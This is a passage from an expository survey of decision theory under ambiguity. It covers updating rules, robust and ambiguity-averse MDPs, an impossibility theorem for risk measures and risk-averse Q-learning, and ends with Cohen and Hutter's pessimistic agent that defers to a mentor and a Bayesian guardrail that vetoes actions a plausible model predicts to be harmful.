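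### Rules that remember the original plan

Another response gives up consequentialism and lets the agent's updated preferences depend on what it originally planned. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff developed rules of this kind in 2007 and 2009. Savochkin and colleagues explain that these rules require less of the agent than full time consistency does. Suppose the agent ranks plan r first, f second and g third. After the evidence arrives, r must still rank first, but the order of f and g may reverse.

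For a smooth agent, Hanany and Klibanoff's rule first updates the weight on each prior by Bayes' rule, and then multiplies it by

φ′(expected utility of the best plan before the news) / φ′(its expected utility after the news).

Both expected utilities use the prior in question, and φ′ is the slope of φ. Suppose the agent with φ(y) = ln(1 + y) planned to take bet IV. After learning "not yellow", it gives an urn with no yellow balls 203 times the weight of an urn with no black ones. It values bet IV at about $53 and bet III at about $44, so it keeps to its plan. If the choice had been between bets I and II, it would have planned to take bet I, and the same evidence would have left the two weights almost equal. The agent has the same evidence and the same remaining options in both problems, but forms very different beliefs about the urn.

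Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who work on the theory of AI alignment, use a related idea in infra-Bayesianism. They developed it for learning agents whose environment is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe completely. The agent keeps a record of the value it would have received in branches that did not occur, instead of changing the weights.

For each prior P, the agent stores two things after learning E. It keeps the original probabilities of the cases that are still possible, without rescaling them to add up to one. It also keeps a constant, which is the part of the plan's expected utility under P that came from the cases now ruled out. The value of an option is then

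min over P of {Σ P(ω)u(ω) + constant for P}, summing over the cases ω in E.

After the news "not yellow", each prior puts 1/3 on red and x on black. If the agent was choosing between bets III and IV, yellow would have paid out, so the constant is 2/3 − x. A bet on red is then worth the minimum of 1/3 + (2/3 − x), which is 1/3, and a bet on black is worth x + (2/3 − x) = 2/3. If the agent was choosing between bets I and II, yellow would have paid nothing, so the constant is 0. Red is then worth 1/3 and black is worth 0. These values are the same as before the news, so the agent keeps both of its original preferences. Kosoy and Appel also rescale the values at the end, but this doesn't affect the ranking.

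Like the remembered target for CVaR, the constant carries forward what the agent needs to know about the original problem. To compute it correctly, the agent must know what it would have received on the other branches, including the results of choices it would have made there. An agent that has forgotten what it had committed to do there, or that started work after the news arrived, cannot compute the constant.

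In Siniscalchi's 2011 model, by contrast, the agent judges options only by what can still happen, and accepts that its preferences may reverse. But it foresees the reversals and chooses the best plan among those it will carry out. In the urn example, a maxmin agent in this model knows that it will take bet III after "not yellow", so it would pay to commit to bet IV or to avoid the news. This approach requires no special updating rule or memory of the original plan, but the agent has to predict its own later choices correctly.

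All of these rules start from the original set of priors and the evidence. They do not cover an agent that replaces its priors for some other reason.

### Is ambiguity aversion a mistake?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that problems like these count against ambiguity aversion itself. They say that if we accept the usual choices at the urn as rational, we must also accept behaviour that most economists would consider absurd, such as sensitivity to sunk costs and aversion to information.

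Both criticisms apply to agents described above. An agent that follows Hanany and Klibanoff's rule chooses between red and black according to a prize for yellow that it can no longer win, much as a person might sit through a dull film because the ticket was expensive. An agent that foresees its own reversals pays to avoid information. An agent with a rectangular set does neither, but it no longer makes the usual choices when the evidence is whether the ball is yellow.

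Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object to calling a set of priors a "belief". Economists expect beliefs to change with evidence in a definite way, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein think the theory of ambiguity aversion has no useful account of how they change. The urn gives their complaint some support. After "not yellow", the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1 if the agent updates every prior, and exactly 1/3 if it uses maximum likelihood. Epstein and Schneider's theorem selects one rule, but only for agents whose sets of priors are rectangular.

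Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest a simpler explanation of Ellsberg's evidence. In everyday life, it is wise to avoid bets with unknown odds, because whoever offers the bet may know more about the odds or be able to manipulate them. People may carry this habit into experiments where it doesn't apply. If so, their usual choices are an understandable error and don't require a revision of the theory of rational choice.

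*Economics and Philosophy* published the critique in a special issue with several replies. The *Introduction to the Special Issue of Economics and Philosophy on Ambiguity Aversion* says that the theory had grown quickly for 20 years but its philosophical side had received too little attention. Siniscalchi's reply about the value of commitment answers the charge about information, but it answers less well the charge about sunk costs, which concerns agents that do stick to their plans.

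Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler defend ambiguity aversion on different grounds in the same issue. They argue that any single prior is arbitrary without enough information, and that admitting this can be more rational than acting on a prior one cannot justify, even if it makes one's choices somewhat less consistent. Other defenders add that thoughtful people may endorse ambiguity-averse choices on reflection, and that the critics underrate how well such preferences help explain economic behaviour.

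In *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede part of this. They credit Gilboa, Schmeidler and Truman Bewley with exposing important weaknesses in the foundations of economics, since Bayesian theory doesn't explain what makes a belief reasonable or how an agent should form one. The two sides therefore agree that single priors are often hard to justify, but disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is a good remedy.

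For someone designing a machine, the sunk-cost objection seems less serious than the objection about updating. A machine that carries out a plan its designer approved in advance is doing what the designer wanted, even if the choice looks odd to someone who sees only the last step. But the designer also has to choose an updating rule, and that choice can determine what the machine does.

### An experiment on inconsistency under ambiguity

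*Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity* (Caferra, Hey and colleagues, 2023) tested how 116 economics undergraduates at the University of Bari handled ambiguous choices in sequence. Half could earn money from their choices, and the other half made hypothetical choices.

In each of 35 problems, the subject divided 40 tokens between "left" and "right". A random move then picked one side, and the subject kept only the tokens on that side and divided them between left and right again. A second random move determined how many tokens the subject finished with. For the paid group, the experimenters chose one problem at random and paid half a euro for each remaining token.

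Subjects did not know the odds, but they could roughly estimate them from an "Ambiguity Box", a display of squares that constantly switched between two colours. The share of squares in each colour stayed equal to the true probability, though subjects could not count the squares.

The study fitted four models to each subject's choices. In one, subjects maximise expected utility and are neutral towards ambiguity. In the other three, subjects weigh the worst expected utility within a range of probabilities against the best one, but differ in how they handle the second stage. Resolute subjects make a plan and keep to it. Sophisticated subjects predict their later choices and work backwards. Myopic subjects treat each stage as if it were the last, and are the only type that can be inconsistent.

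| Best-fitting type | Paid (58 subjects) | Unpaid (58 subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 33 (57%) | 39 (67%) |
| Resolute | 21 (36%) | 14 (24%) |
| Sophisticated | 1 (2%) | 0 |
| Myopic | 3 (5%) | 5 (9%) |

Caferra and colleagues find the result reassuring because very few subjects appear inconsistent. They also conclude that money makes people more attentive to ambiguity, because fewer of the paid subjects fit expected utility and more of them are resolute. They report a p-value of 0.008 for this shift, but an ordinary two-sample test comparing 21 resolute subjects out of 58 with 14 out of 58 gives about 0.16, so the evidence for an effect of payment is weak.

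The method is also poor at telling the consistent types apart. When the researchers simulated subjects of known types, it identified every myopic subject correctly, but only 68% of resolute subjects, 60% of sophisticated ones and 50% of expected-utility ones. It misclassified 38% of the expected-utility subjects as resolute. One reason may be that the fitted ranges of probabilities are narrow, typically no more than 5% either side of the true value. A subject facing a true chance of 60% would consider only chances between 57% and 63%, and would behave much like someone with a single prior.

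The four types also leave out the agent that reverses its plan at the urn. Unlike a myopic subject, who never makes a complete plan, that agent chooses the best complete plan and then changes its mind after the news. The low number of myopic subjects shows that few people ignored the second stage, but we can't infer from it how many planned for that stage and then changed their plans. The Bari results therefore do not contradict Dominiak and colleagues' finding that time consistency failed more often than consequentialism with Ellsberg's urn.

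## Planning in an environment whose workings are uncertain

An agent with a rectangular set of priors can plan by working backwards, because the worst case it considers after each piece of news is the one it used when making the plan. The same structure helps an agent that does not know its environment's transition probabilities. Such an agent usually estimates them from limited data, and the best plan under those estimates can do badly if they are wrong.

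A robust Markov decision process (robust MDP) uses a set of possible transition probabilities, called an uncertainty set, instead of a single estimate. The agent ranks policies by their lowest expected return over this set, which is maxmin expected utility with utility linear in return.

### Value iteration with a worst case

In 2005, Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed how to solve robust MDPs by dynamic programming. Let U(s, a) be the set of next-state distributions that the agent considers possible after action a in state s, and let γ be the discount factor. The recursion is

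V(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′)[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

This is the ordinary recursion with an added minimum, which picks the distribution that is worst for the action under consideration.

Suppose an agent operates a machine that is either working or broken, with γ = 0.9.

| State and action | Reward | What may happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Working, run fast | 10 | breaks with a chance between 0.1 and 0.5 |
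| Working, run slowly | 7 | breaks with a chance between 0 and 0.1 |
| Broken, repair | 0 | works again with a chance between 0.4 and 1 |

Value iteration starts from a guess, here V = 0 in both states, and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the recursion. In the first step, only the immediate reward counts, so the agent runs the machine fast. This gives V = 10 for a working machine and V = 0 for a broken one.

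In the second step, a breakdown reduces the agent's future reward. The worst case for running the machine fast is a breakdown chance of 0.5, so this action is worth 10 + 0.9 · 0.5 · 10 = 14.5. The worst case for running it slowly is a breakdown chance of 0.1, so this action is worth 7 + 0.9 · 0.9 · 10 = 15.1. The agent now prefers to run the machine slowly. For a broken machine, the worst repair chance is 0.4, which gives a value of 0.9 · 0.4 · 10 = 3.6.

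Each further step multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. The values settle at about 58.5 for a working machine and 45.8 for a broken one, and the agent keeps running the machine slowly. An agent that used the midpoint of each range would always run it fast and expect a return of about 73.0. If the worst probabilities were true, that policy would return only about 50.5.

Finding the minimum is easy here because there are only two possible next states. With more states, the agent has to solve a small optimisation problem for each action. Researchers have found fast ways of solving it for many common uncertainty sets, such as the set of all distributions within a fixed relative entropy of an estimate.

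### What rectangularity allows and excludes

The recursion finds a separate worst case for every state and action. This is correct if the uncertainty set is state-action-wise rectangular (sa-rectangular), meaning that any distribution the agent considers possible for one state and action can occur together with any it considers possible for another. State-wise rectangularity (s-rectangularity) is a less strict condition that lets the unknown probabilities of different actions depend on one another within a state, but not across states.

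*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes a small environment in which this difference matters. The agent has two actions in the starting state. One leads to a good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, where p can be any number from 0 to 1. Otherwise, the agent reaches a bad state. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start.

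If both actions depend on the same p, the set is s-rectangular. Always taking the same action has a worst-case return of 0, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. In the sa-rectangular version, each action has its own p, so both could be as bad as possible at once and the coin doesn't help. The best policy under s-rectangularity may therefore have to randomise, much as a coin toss between black and yellow removed the ambiguity at Ellsberg's urn. The recursion allows this by choosing the probabilities of taking each action that maximise the worst-case value. Grand-Clément points out that random choices can be hard to justify to the people who carry them out, for instance when the actions are medical treatments.

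Neither version can represent a link between states. Suppose that machines which break often do so because of a part that is quick to replace. As the chance of a breakdown rises from 0.1 to 0.5 when running fast and from 0 to 0.1 when running slowly, the chance of repair then rises steadily from 0.4 to 1. The worst return is now about 69.0 from always running fast and about 64.2 from always running slowly. The recursion still selects running slowly, because it combines the highest breakdown chance with the lowest repair chance, although no possible machine has both.

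*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that this limitation is general. Only s-rectangular and sa-rectangular uncertainty sets work with dynamic programming in every problem. Some other sets also satisfy the recursion, but they give no meaningfully different assessment of a policy's performance. Goyal and Grand-Clément had already proposed a different structure in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) to allow links between states. In their structure, a small number of underlying factors determine all the transition probabilities. The quality of the machine's parts could be one such factor. These models are less pessimistic, but they support dynamic programming only under extra assumptions, such as that rewards do not depend on the next state.

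### Weighing the possible models

An agent can also be less pessimistic by giving some models more weight than others. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, call the resulting framework an ambiguity-averse MDP. The agent has a probability distribution over transition models. For each policy, it computes the expected return under every model, which gives a distribution of expected returns, and then applies a risk measure ρ to that distribution:

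value of π at s = ρ(V^{π,P}(s)), where P is the random transition model.

The agent is therefore cautious about which model is right, but risk-neutral about chance outcomes within each model. If ρ is the entropic risk measure, this approach is the smooth rule with exponential φ and linear utility.

Suppose the machine's repair chance is known to be 0.4, and two models of its breakdowns are equally likely. Both breakdown chances are at the bottom of their ranges in the mild model and at the top in the harsh model.

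| Policy | Mild model | Harsh model | Average | CVaR, q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 83.6 | 50.5 | 67.1 | 56.1 |
| Always slow | 70.0 | 58.5 | 64.3 | 60.5 |

Running fast has the better average, while running slowly has the better CVaR at q = 0.6. By changing q, a designer could choose any degree of caution between the average and the worst case. Comparing two policies is easy, but with many states the agent needs an efficient way to search for the best policy.

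The difficulty of the search depends partly on whether the unknown model can change. A static model is drawn at random once, at the start, and then stays the same. A resampled model is drawn again at every step, independently and from the same distribution. A machine with an unknown defect fits the static case, while a machine whose reliability depends on each day's unpredictable weather is closer to the resampled case.

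The table below shows how hard it is to find a best policy, according to Benyamine and colleagues. For the worst and best cases, they assume a rectangular and convex uncertainty set. "Hard" means NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as problems grow.

| Risk measure across models | Static models | Resampled models |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case (robust MDP) | efficient | efficient |
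| Best case ("optimistic" MDP) | efficient | efficient |
| Expected value | hard | efficient |
| VaR | hard | hard |

Optimizing the expected value over static models is hard, even with only two equally weighted models. It was still unknown how hard the problem is for CVaR and the entropic risk measure.

### Where the recursion goes wrong

A two-state example from Benyamine and colleagues shows why a static model causes problems even for an agent that is neutral towards ambiguity. The agent has only one action. In the state "Start", it receives a reward of 1 at each step, then either stays in Start with probability X or moves to "End", where it receives nothing for ever. The agent does not know X, but considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The discount factor γ is 1/2.

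If X were known, the value of Start would be 1 + X/2 + (X/2)² + ..., which adds up to 1/(1 − X/2). With a static model, the agent averages this over all values of X:

∫₀¹ dx/(1 − x/2) = 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.386.

A recursion over states has to reproduce this value if we insert it on the right-hand side. The average of X is 1/2, so the right-hand side is

1 + ½ · ½ · 1.386 ≈ 1.347,

which is too low. If we solve the recursion V = 1 + V/4 instead, we get V = 4/3 ≈ 1.333. This is the correct answer for a resampled model, because the chance of staying is then ½ on average at every step, whatever happened before.

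If the model is static, staying in Start is evidence that X is high. The chance of staying twice is the average of X², which is 1/3, compared with 1/4 if the model is resampled. An agent that has stayed once should value Start at about 1.545, and substituting that value gives the correct result, 1 + ½ · ½ · 1.545 ≈ 1.386. The recursion fails because it assigns Start the same value before and after the agent has stayed there.

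Assuming the worst case, X = 0, avoids the problem, because Start is then worth 1 and the recursion also gives 1 + ½ · 0 · 1 = 1. Staying in Start longer doesn't change this, since an agent that updates every prior in the set by Bayes' rule still considers values of X arbitrarily close to 0. The best case, X = 1, gives a value of 2 in both calculations. For robust MDPs with s-rectangular convex sets, the best achievable value is the same whether the worst-case probabilities stay fixed or can change at each step.

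### An impossibility theorem

The main theorem of Benyamine and colleagues establishes which risk measures allow dynamic programming over states alone. For a fixed policy that takes action a in state s, this requires

V(s) = ρ(Σ P(s′)[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]),

where P(s′) is the uncertain probability of moving to s′. For the best policy, the same equation must hold with a maximum over the agent's choices in front of ρ. The theorem assumes the following:

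- The risk measure is monotone and law-invariant, and it does not give every payoff the same value.
- The recursion holds in every discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions, provided that the unknown probabilities in different states are independent and the set of possible models is convex.

If the model is static, the risk measure must then be the worst case or the best case. If the model is resampled, it can also be the expected value. The theorem rules out all other risk measures, including CVaR with q strictly between 0 and 1, VaR, and the entropic measure with any finite, nonzero α. It applies both to evaluating a fixed policy and to finding the best policy.

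Assuming independence and convexity makes the theorem stronger, because the recursion then has to hold in fewer problems and nearly every measure still fails. Without these assumptions, even the worst-case measure would fail.

A second theorem replaces monotonicity with a continuity condition, under which small changes in the distribution of returns cause only small changes in value. The worst case and the best case both fail this condition, because a tiny probability of an extreme return can change them greatly. For resampled models, only the expected value satisfies the theorem's conditions, and for static models, no objective does.

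For any monotone and translation-invariant measure that satisfies the recursion, some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting point. Value iteration finds such a policy, and so does policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

### How the proof works

The proof uses an environment in which the agent has no choices to make. It moves left with an unknown probability Z and right with probability 1 − Z. Its expected return is then an unknown amount X on the left or Y on the right, and X, Y and Z are independent. The recursion replaces X and Y by their risk values, so it requires

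ρ(γ[ZX + (1 − Z)Y]) = ρ(γ[Zρ(X) + (1 − Z)ρ(Y)]).

Benyamine and colleagues first show that ρ must value a guaranteed amount at that amount. Setting Z = 1 then gives ρ(γX) = γρ(X), so ρ is positively homogeneous, which excludes the entropic measure. Setting Z = ½ gives ρ(X + Y) = ρ(X) + ρ(Y) for independent X and Y, which excludes CVaR. For example, let X and Y each be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. At q = 0.5, their CVaRs are 0.25 each, which add up to 0.5, but the CVaR of their sum is about 0.67 because the two are not always low together.

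*Monotone Additive Statistics*, by Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024), shows that any monotone, law-invariant measure that values a guaranteed payoff at exactly that payoff and is additive for independent payoffs must be a weighted average of entropic measures with different values of α. Doubling all payoffs has the same effect on an entropic agent's attitude to risk as doubling α. Positive homogeneity therefore allows weight only on values of α that doubling leaves unchanged, which are 0 (the expected value), ∞ (the worst case) and −∞ (the best case).

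It remains to exclude mixtures of the three. Setting Y = 0 in the first equation leads to ρ(ZX) = ρ(Z)ρ(X) for independent amounts that are never negative. Suppose ρ gives weight v to the expected value, w to the best case and the rest to the worst case, and let X and Z each be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Their product has a mean of 1/4 and can come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, so the equation requires

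v/4 + w = (v/2 + w)².

This holds only if one of the three has all the weight. For instance, an equal mixture of the best and worst cases gives ½ on the left and ¼ on the right. The two-state example then rules out the expected value for static models.

### Why the entropic measure works for known odds

This is compatible with Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem that the entropic family is the only family of law-invariant risk measures that is consistent over time. Their theorem concerns an agent that is cautious about random outcomes whose probabilities it knows. In an ambiguity-averse MDP, the agent averages over random outcomes and is cautious only about which model is correct.

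Suppose the agent has a known chance of ½ of reaching a second stage, and otherwise gets nothing. The second stage pays 100 or 0, each with probability ½. If both stages are luck with known odds, an entropic agent with α = 0.01 values the second stage at 38.0. It values a half chance of 38.0 at 17.2, the same as a quarter chance of 100.

Now suppose that the second stage pays 100 for certain under one model and 0 under the other, and that the two models are equally likely. The agent still values the second stage at 38.0 once it arrives there. Working backwards, it is risk-neutral about whether it gets there, so it values the start at ½ · 38.0 = 19.0. If it instead applies the measure once, to the expected return from the start, that return is 50 under one model and 0 under the other, and the agent values it at 21.9. This value is higher because the chance of reaching the second stage halves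 the stakes, and an entropic agent is less cautious about smaller stakes.

Transition probabilities multiply later values in every MDP, so a risk measure that depends on the size of the stakes cannot satisfy the recursion. Discounting causes the same problem even when the probabilities are known, so a time-consistent entropic agent must reduce α over time.

### Ways around the theorem

A designer who wants a degree of caution between the average and the worst case has to give up something else. Benyamine and colleagues show that using one risk measure for the overall objective and another in the recursion does not help, because the theorem still holds.

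An agent can enlarge its state, as an agent that uses CVaR with known odds does by remembering a target. In the two-state example, an ambiguity-neutral agent only needs to remember how many steps it has spent in Start. After k steps of staying, its estimate of the chance of staying again is (k + 1)/(k + 2), and a recursion with a separate value for each k is correct. In a larger environment, the agent would have to track its beliefs about every unknown probability. Since the problem is NP-hard even with two equally likely static models, a larger state cannot make it easy in general. Benyamine and colleagues suggest that a larger state may work for CVaR and other law-invariant measures across models, but they do not construct one.

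The agent can also search over policies directly. It starts with some policy, estimates how small changes would affect the risk-adjusted return, and adjusts the policy in the direction that improves that return. This needs no recursion, so it works with any risk measure for which the agent can estimate the effect of a change. But the search may stop at a policy that is better than its neighbours without being the best overall. And if the best policy depends on the whole history, a search limited to policies that depend only on the current state cannot find it.

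The remaining option is to nest the measure by applying it at every step. In the two-state example, nested CVaR at q = 0.5 gives Start a value of about 1.143, while applying CVaR once across the static models gives about 1.151. Nesting keeps the state small, but the resulting measure is not law-invariant, and its value can depend on the order in which rewards arrive. Nesting also makes caution compound over many steps.

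When the odds are known, nesting a coherent measure amounts to solving a robust MDP. By the dual representation, each one-step measure is the lowest expected value over a set of distributions around the agent's model, with a separate set for each state and action. For example, an agent that thinks the machine breaks with probability 0.3 when run fast and applies CVaR at q = 0.6 to each transition plans as if the probability were 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which is the worst case from the first example. A designer can therefore obtain an uncertainty set from a single model and a risk level, but this set may not reflect what the agent is unsure about.

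### Learning with nested risk measures

Nesting is harder when the agent has no transition model and has to learn from experience. An agent that maximises expected value can learn from one observed next state at a time, because these observations are right on average. The same method fails for a risk measure such as CVaR, because the CVaR of a single outcome is just that outcome. Averaging many of these values therefore gives the expected value, without any risk aversion.

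Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, solve this with mini-batch risk measures. The agent draws N possible next states from the same state and action and applies a risk measure to the batch. They define the transition's risk value as the average result over all possible batches, so each batch gives an unbiased estimate.

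The simplest version takes the worst outcome in the batch. With N = 2, this is the same as rank-dependent utility with r(p) = p², so the coin gamble that pays $100 or nothing is again worth $25. A designer can make the measure less risk-averse by mixing it with the batch average, and with equal weights the gamble is worth $37.50. The batch stays small permanently, since the aim is not to approximate another measure by increasing N.

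Their algorithm is a form of Q-learning, in which the agent learns a value for each action in each state. To handle large numbers of states, it represents these values as weighted sums of d features. Each training episode has two passes:

- Working backwards from the last stage, the agent uses regression to fit the weights to all the batches it has stored. It then makes the values of unfamiliar actions somewhat more favourable, to encourage exploration.
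- Working forwards, the agent takes the action with the best value, draws a new batch of N next states, and continues from one of them at random.

A "lazy" version reduces computation by recalculating the best next actions for only a small share of the stored batches in each episode (1% in the experiments) and reusing earlier choices for the rest.

Ruszczyński and Zhang prove a bound on regret, which is the total amount by which the agent falls short of the optimal policy during training. For H stages, K episodes and N ≥ 2, regret is with high probability at most of the order of

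d^{3/2} · H · N^{H−1} · √K,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Because of the √K, the average shortfall per episode approaches zero. But the factor N^{H−1} grows exponentially with the number of stages. It is 128 for N = 2 and eight stages, and more than 500,000 for twenty stages. It arises because the worst of N draws can give an outcome up to N times its normal weight at each stage, and these weights multiply. Mixing in the average helps. With equal weights and N = 2, the base falls from 2 to 1.5, and the factor for eight stages is about 17. Exponential growth is unavoidable in general, and other researchers have proved a matching kind of lower bound for the entropic measure.

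The bound assumes that the features can represent the risk of every transition exactly. It also does not cover the lazy version, which Ruszczyński and Zhang present as a heuristic and use in all their risk-averse experiments.

The first experiment is an assignment problem. Eight jobs of random value arrive one at a time, and the agent must assign each to one of the remaining workers, who differ in skill. When rewards are deterministic, the agent receives the job's value multiplied by the worker's skill. When rewards are random, it receives the job's full value with a probability equal to the worker's skill, and otherwise nothing.

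Ruszczyński and Zhang first tested the algorithm without risk aversion, because a formula gives the optimal policy for that case. After 5,000 training episodes with random rewards and N = 2, the full method reached an average reward of 2.4486 in 1,907 seconds, and the lazy method reached 2.4488 in 835 seconds. The optimal policy's average reward was 2.4492. They then trained risk-averse policies with N = 2 and equal weights on the average and the worst of each batch.

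The second experiment is a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly divides three units of capital among five options with unknown average rewards. The table shows the results for both problems with eight stages.

| Problem | Policy | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment, certain rewards | Risk-neutral | 2.4488 | 0.6076 |
| | Risk-averse | 2.4320 | 0.5848 |
| Assignment, random rewards | Risk-neutral | 2.4515 | 0.8822 |
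| | Risk-averse | 2.4273 | 0.8713 |
| Bandit | Risk-neutral | 13.0104 | 2.4105 |
| | Risk-averse | 12.9604 | 2.3438 |

In the assignment problem with certain rewards, the risk-averse policy lowers the average reward by 0.7% and the standard deviation by 3.8%. In the bandit problem, it lowers them by 0.4% and 2.8%. When the assignment problem has random rewards, the standard deviation falls by only 1.2%. Ruszczyński and Zhang tested each assignment policy on 10,000 episodes, and if the two policies faced different episodes, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. They say the effects in the assignment problem are small because its risk is difficult to control.

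In a four-stage version of the bandit problem, the risk-averse policy sometimes had a higher average reward as well as a lower standard deviation, especially when the agent started with uninformative beliefs. Ruszczyński and Zhang think this is probably because their features describe the problem only crudely, and caution during learning protects the agent from the resulting errors. They did not test this explanation, and the advantage shrank with more stages.

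The method also needs several samples of the next state from the same state and action. A simulator can supply them, but an agent acting in the world usually sees only one outcome each time it acts.

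## Agents that ask or refuse when a plausible model predicts harm

In a robust MDP, the designer fixes the set of possible models in advance, so the agent may guard against a model long after the evidence has made it implausible. Other designs use the evidence to choose the set, so some models leave it and others may enter as the agent learns. If a model in the current set predicts something bad, the agent either asks a trusted mentor to act or refuses to act.

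### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, wanted an agent that avoids failures its designers cannot describe in advance. Their agent has a countable list of world models. Each one gives probabilities for the next observation and reward, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At every step, the agent does the following:

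1. It updates the weight of each model by Bayes' rule.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the top ones until their total weight exceeds β, the level of pessimism. At β = 0.95, it keeps just enough models to cover more than 95% of its beliefs.
3. It applies maxmin to the models it has kept, selecting the policy with the best worst-case expected discounted reward. Call this value Y.
4. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and computes the value X of letting that mentor act in that world. If X exceeds Y by more than a random positive amount, or if Y is 0, the real mentor chooses the action. Otherwise, the agent takes the first action of its selected policy.

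The random amount in the fourth step can be very small, so the agent has some chance of asking whenever the mentor might do even slightly better. Asking matters because a pessimistic agent does not explore on its own and learns what else is possible from the mentor's actions.

### An observation that removes a feared model

The following example, which is not from Cohen and Hutter, leaves out discounting and the mentor. An agent runs a test and then finishes a job with either a quick method or a slow one. The slow method always earns 0.5. The agent has three models of the quick method.

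| Model | Weight at the start | Chance of passing the test | Expected reward of quick method | Weight after a pass | Weight after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 0.60 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Medium-risk | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| High-risk | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

Let β = 0.95. At the start, the agent gives the two most likely models a total probability of only 0.9, so it keeps all three. If it plans to use the quick method after a pass and the slow one after a fail, its expected reward under the high-risk model is 0.3 · 0.1 + 0.7 · 0.5 = 0.38. Using the slow method in both cases earns 0.5 under every model, so the agent plans to do that.

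Suppose the test passes. The low-risk and medium-risk models now cover 96% of the agent's beliefs, so the agent drops the high-risk model. The worst case for the quick method rises to 0.8, so the agent uses it after all.

The agent had the information to foresee this, since it could calculate at the start that a pass was 84% likely and would rule out the high-risk model. But when it compared plans, it judged every later choice by the models it was guarding against at the start, so the rule is not time-consistent. Before the test, the agent would give up as much as 0.12 of reward to remove the quick method as an option or to skip the test.

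The set of models the agent takes into account can also grow. At β = 0.85, the agent ignores the high-risk model at first and plans to use the quick method whatever the test result. If the result is a fail, the high-risk model becomes the most likely of the three, and the agent switches to the slow method.

Epstein and Schneider's theorem requires the agent to update every prior, but Cohen and Hutter's agent discards some, which helps explain why its plan reverses. If the agent in the example kept all three models and updated each one, the quick method would still have a worst case of 0.1 after a pass, and the agent would keep to its plan. But it would never use the quick method, however many tests passed, because passes can never rule out the high-risk model. The agent can become less cautious only by dropping models, which also causes it to reverse its plan.

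### What the pessimistic agent guarantees

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result is that, for any event E, the agent will probably never be the first to cause E if β is close enough to 1, even if the designers never thought of E. An event here is any condition on the history and the current action that a program can check within set limits on time and memory.

The proof relies on a model that matches the true world until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Before E happens, this model and the true one make the same predictions, so evidence cannot change the ratio of their weights. While the agent keeps the model in its feared set, any policy that immediately causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore finds a policy with a positive worst-case value or, if there is none, calls the mentor.

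The model stays in the set only if the true model's weight does not fall too far. Misleading evidence can lower that weight, but there is a limit on how often this happens. Let w\* be the current weight of the true model, P\* its probabilities, and w_j and P_j those of each model j. If every observation z is possible under the true model, the expected value of 1/w\* after the next observation is

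Σ P\*(z) · [Σ w_j P_j(z)] / [w\* P\*(z)] = (1/w\*) · Σ w_j Σ P_j(z) = 1/w\*,

with the sums running over observations z and models j. Since 1/w\* does not rise on average, the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. In other words, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the truth never falls below δ times its prior weight.

The chance that the agent causes E first is therefore at most (1 − β) divided by the prior weight of the model that predicts harm from E. If that model has a prior weight of one in a million and the designer accepts a 1% chance of failure, β must be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the true model starts with a larger weight.

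The agent's policy provably gets at least as much reward as the mentor's eventually, and the probability of asking the mentor falls to 0. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and another with reward ½. The agent learns to take the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

These results require the agent's list of models to include the true world with a positive weight, and its list of mentor models to include the mentor's policy. The mentor must always be available, and true rewards must stay above some positive minimum. The agent also needs far more computing power than any real machine has, unless its list of models is very simple. The theorems don't bound how long the agent will take to match the mentor, and the mentor could still cause E.

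### Bounding the chance of harm and vetoing an action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a guardrail, a separate check that accepts or rejects actions another system proposes. Each model the guardrail considers gives a probability that the proposed action will cause harm. The true probability is unknown, but it can't exceed the highest of these if the true model is among those considered.

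The guardrail ranks models by weight and counts a model as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the more likely ones. It vetoes an action if any plausible model gives that action a chance of harm above a chosen limit. A smaller α makes the plausible set larger and the guardrail more cautious. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true model, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true model stays in the set at every step, because of the limit on how far its weight can fall.

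Suppose that in the example above, the quick method causes harm with probability 1% under the low-risk model, 5% under the medium-risk model and 60% under the high-risk model. Let the limit be 10% and α = 0.05. Before the test, the high-risk model is in the set, so the guardrail blocks the quick method. If the test is passed, the high-risk model's weight is 0.04, which is too low for it to stay in the set. The highest remaining estimate is 5%, so the guardrail allows the method. A guardrail that used the weighted average of the estimates would have allowed the method from the start, because the average before the test is 8.1%.

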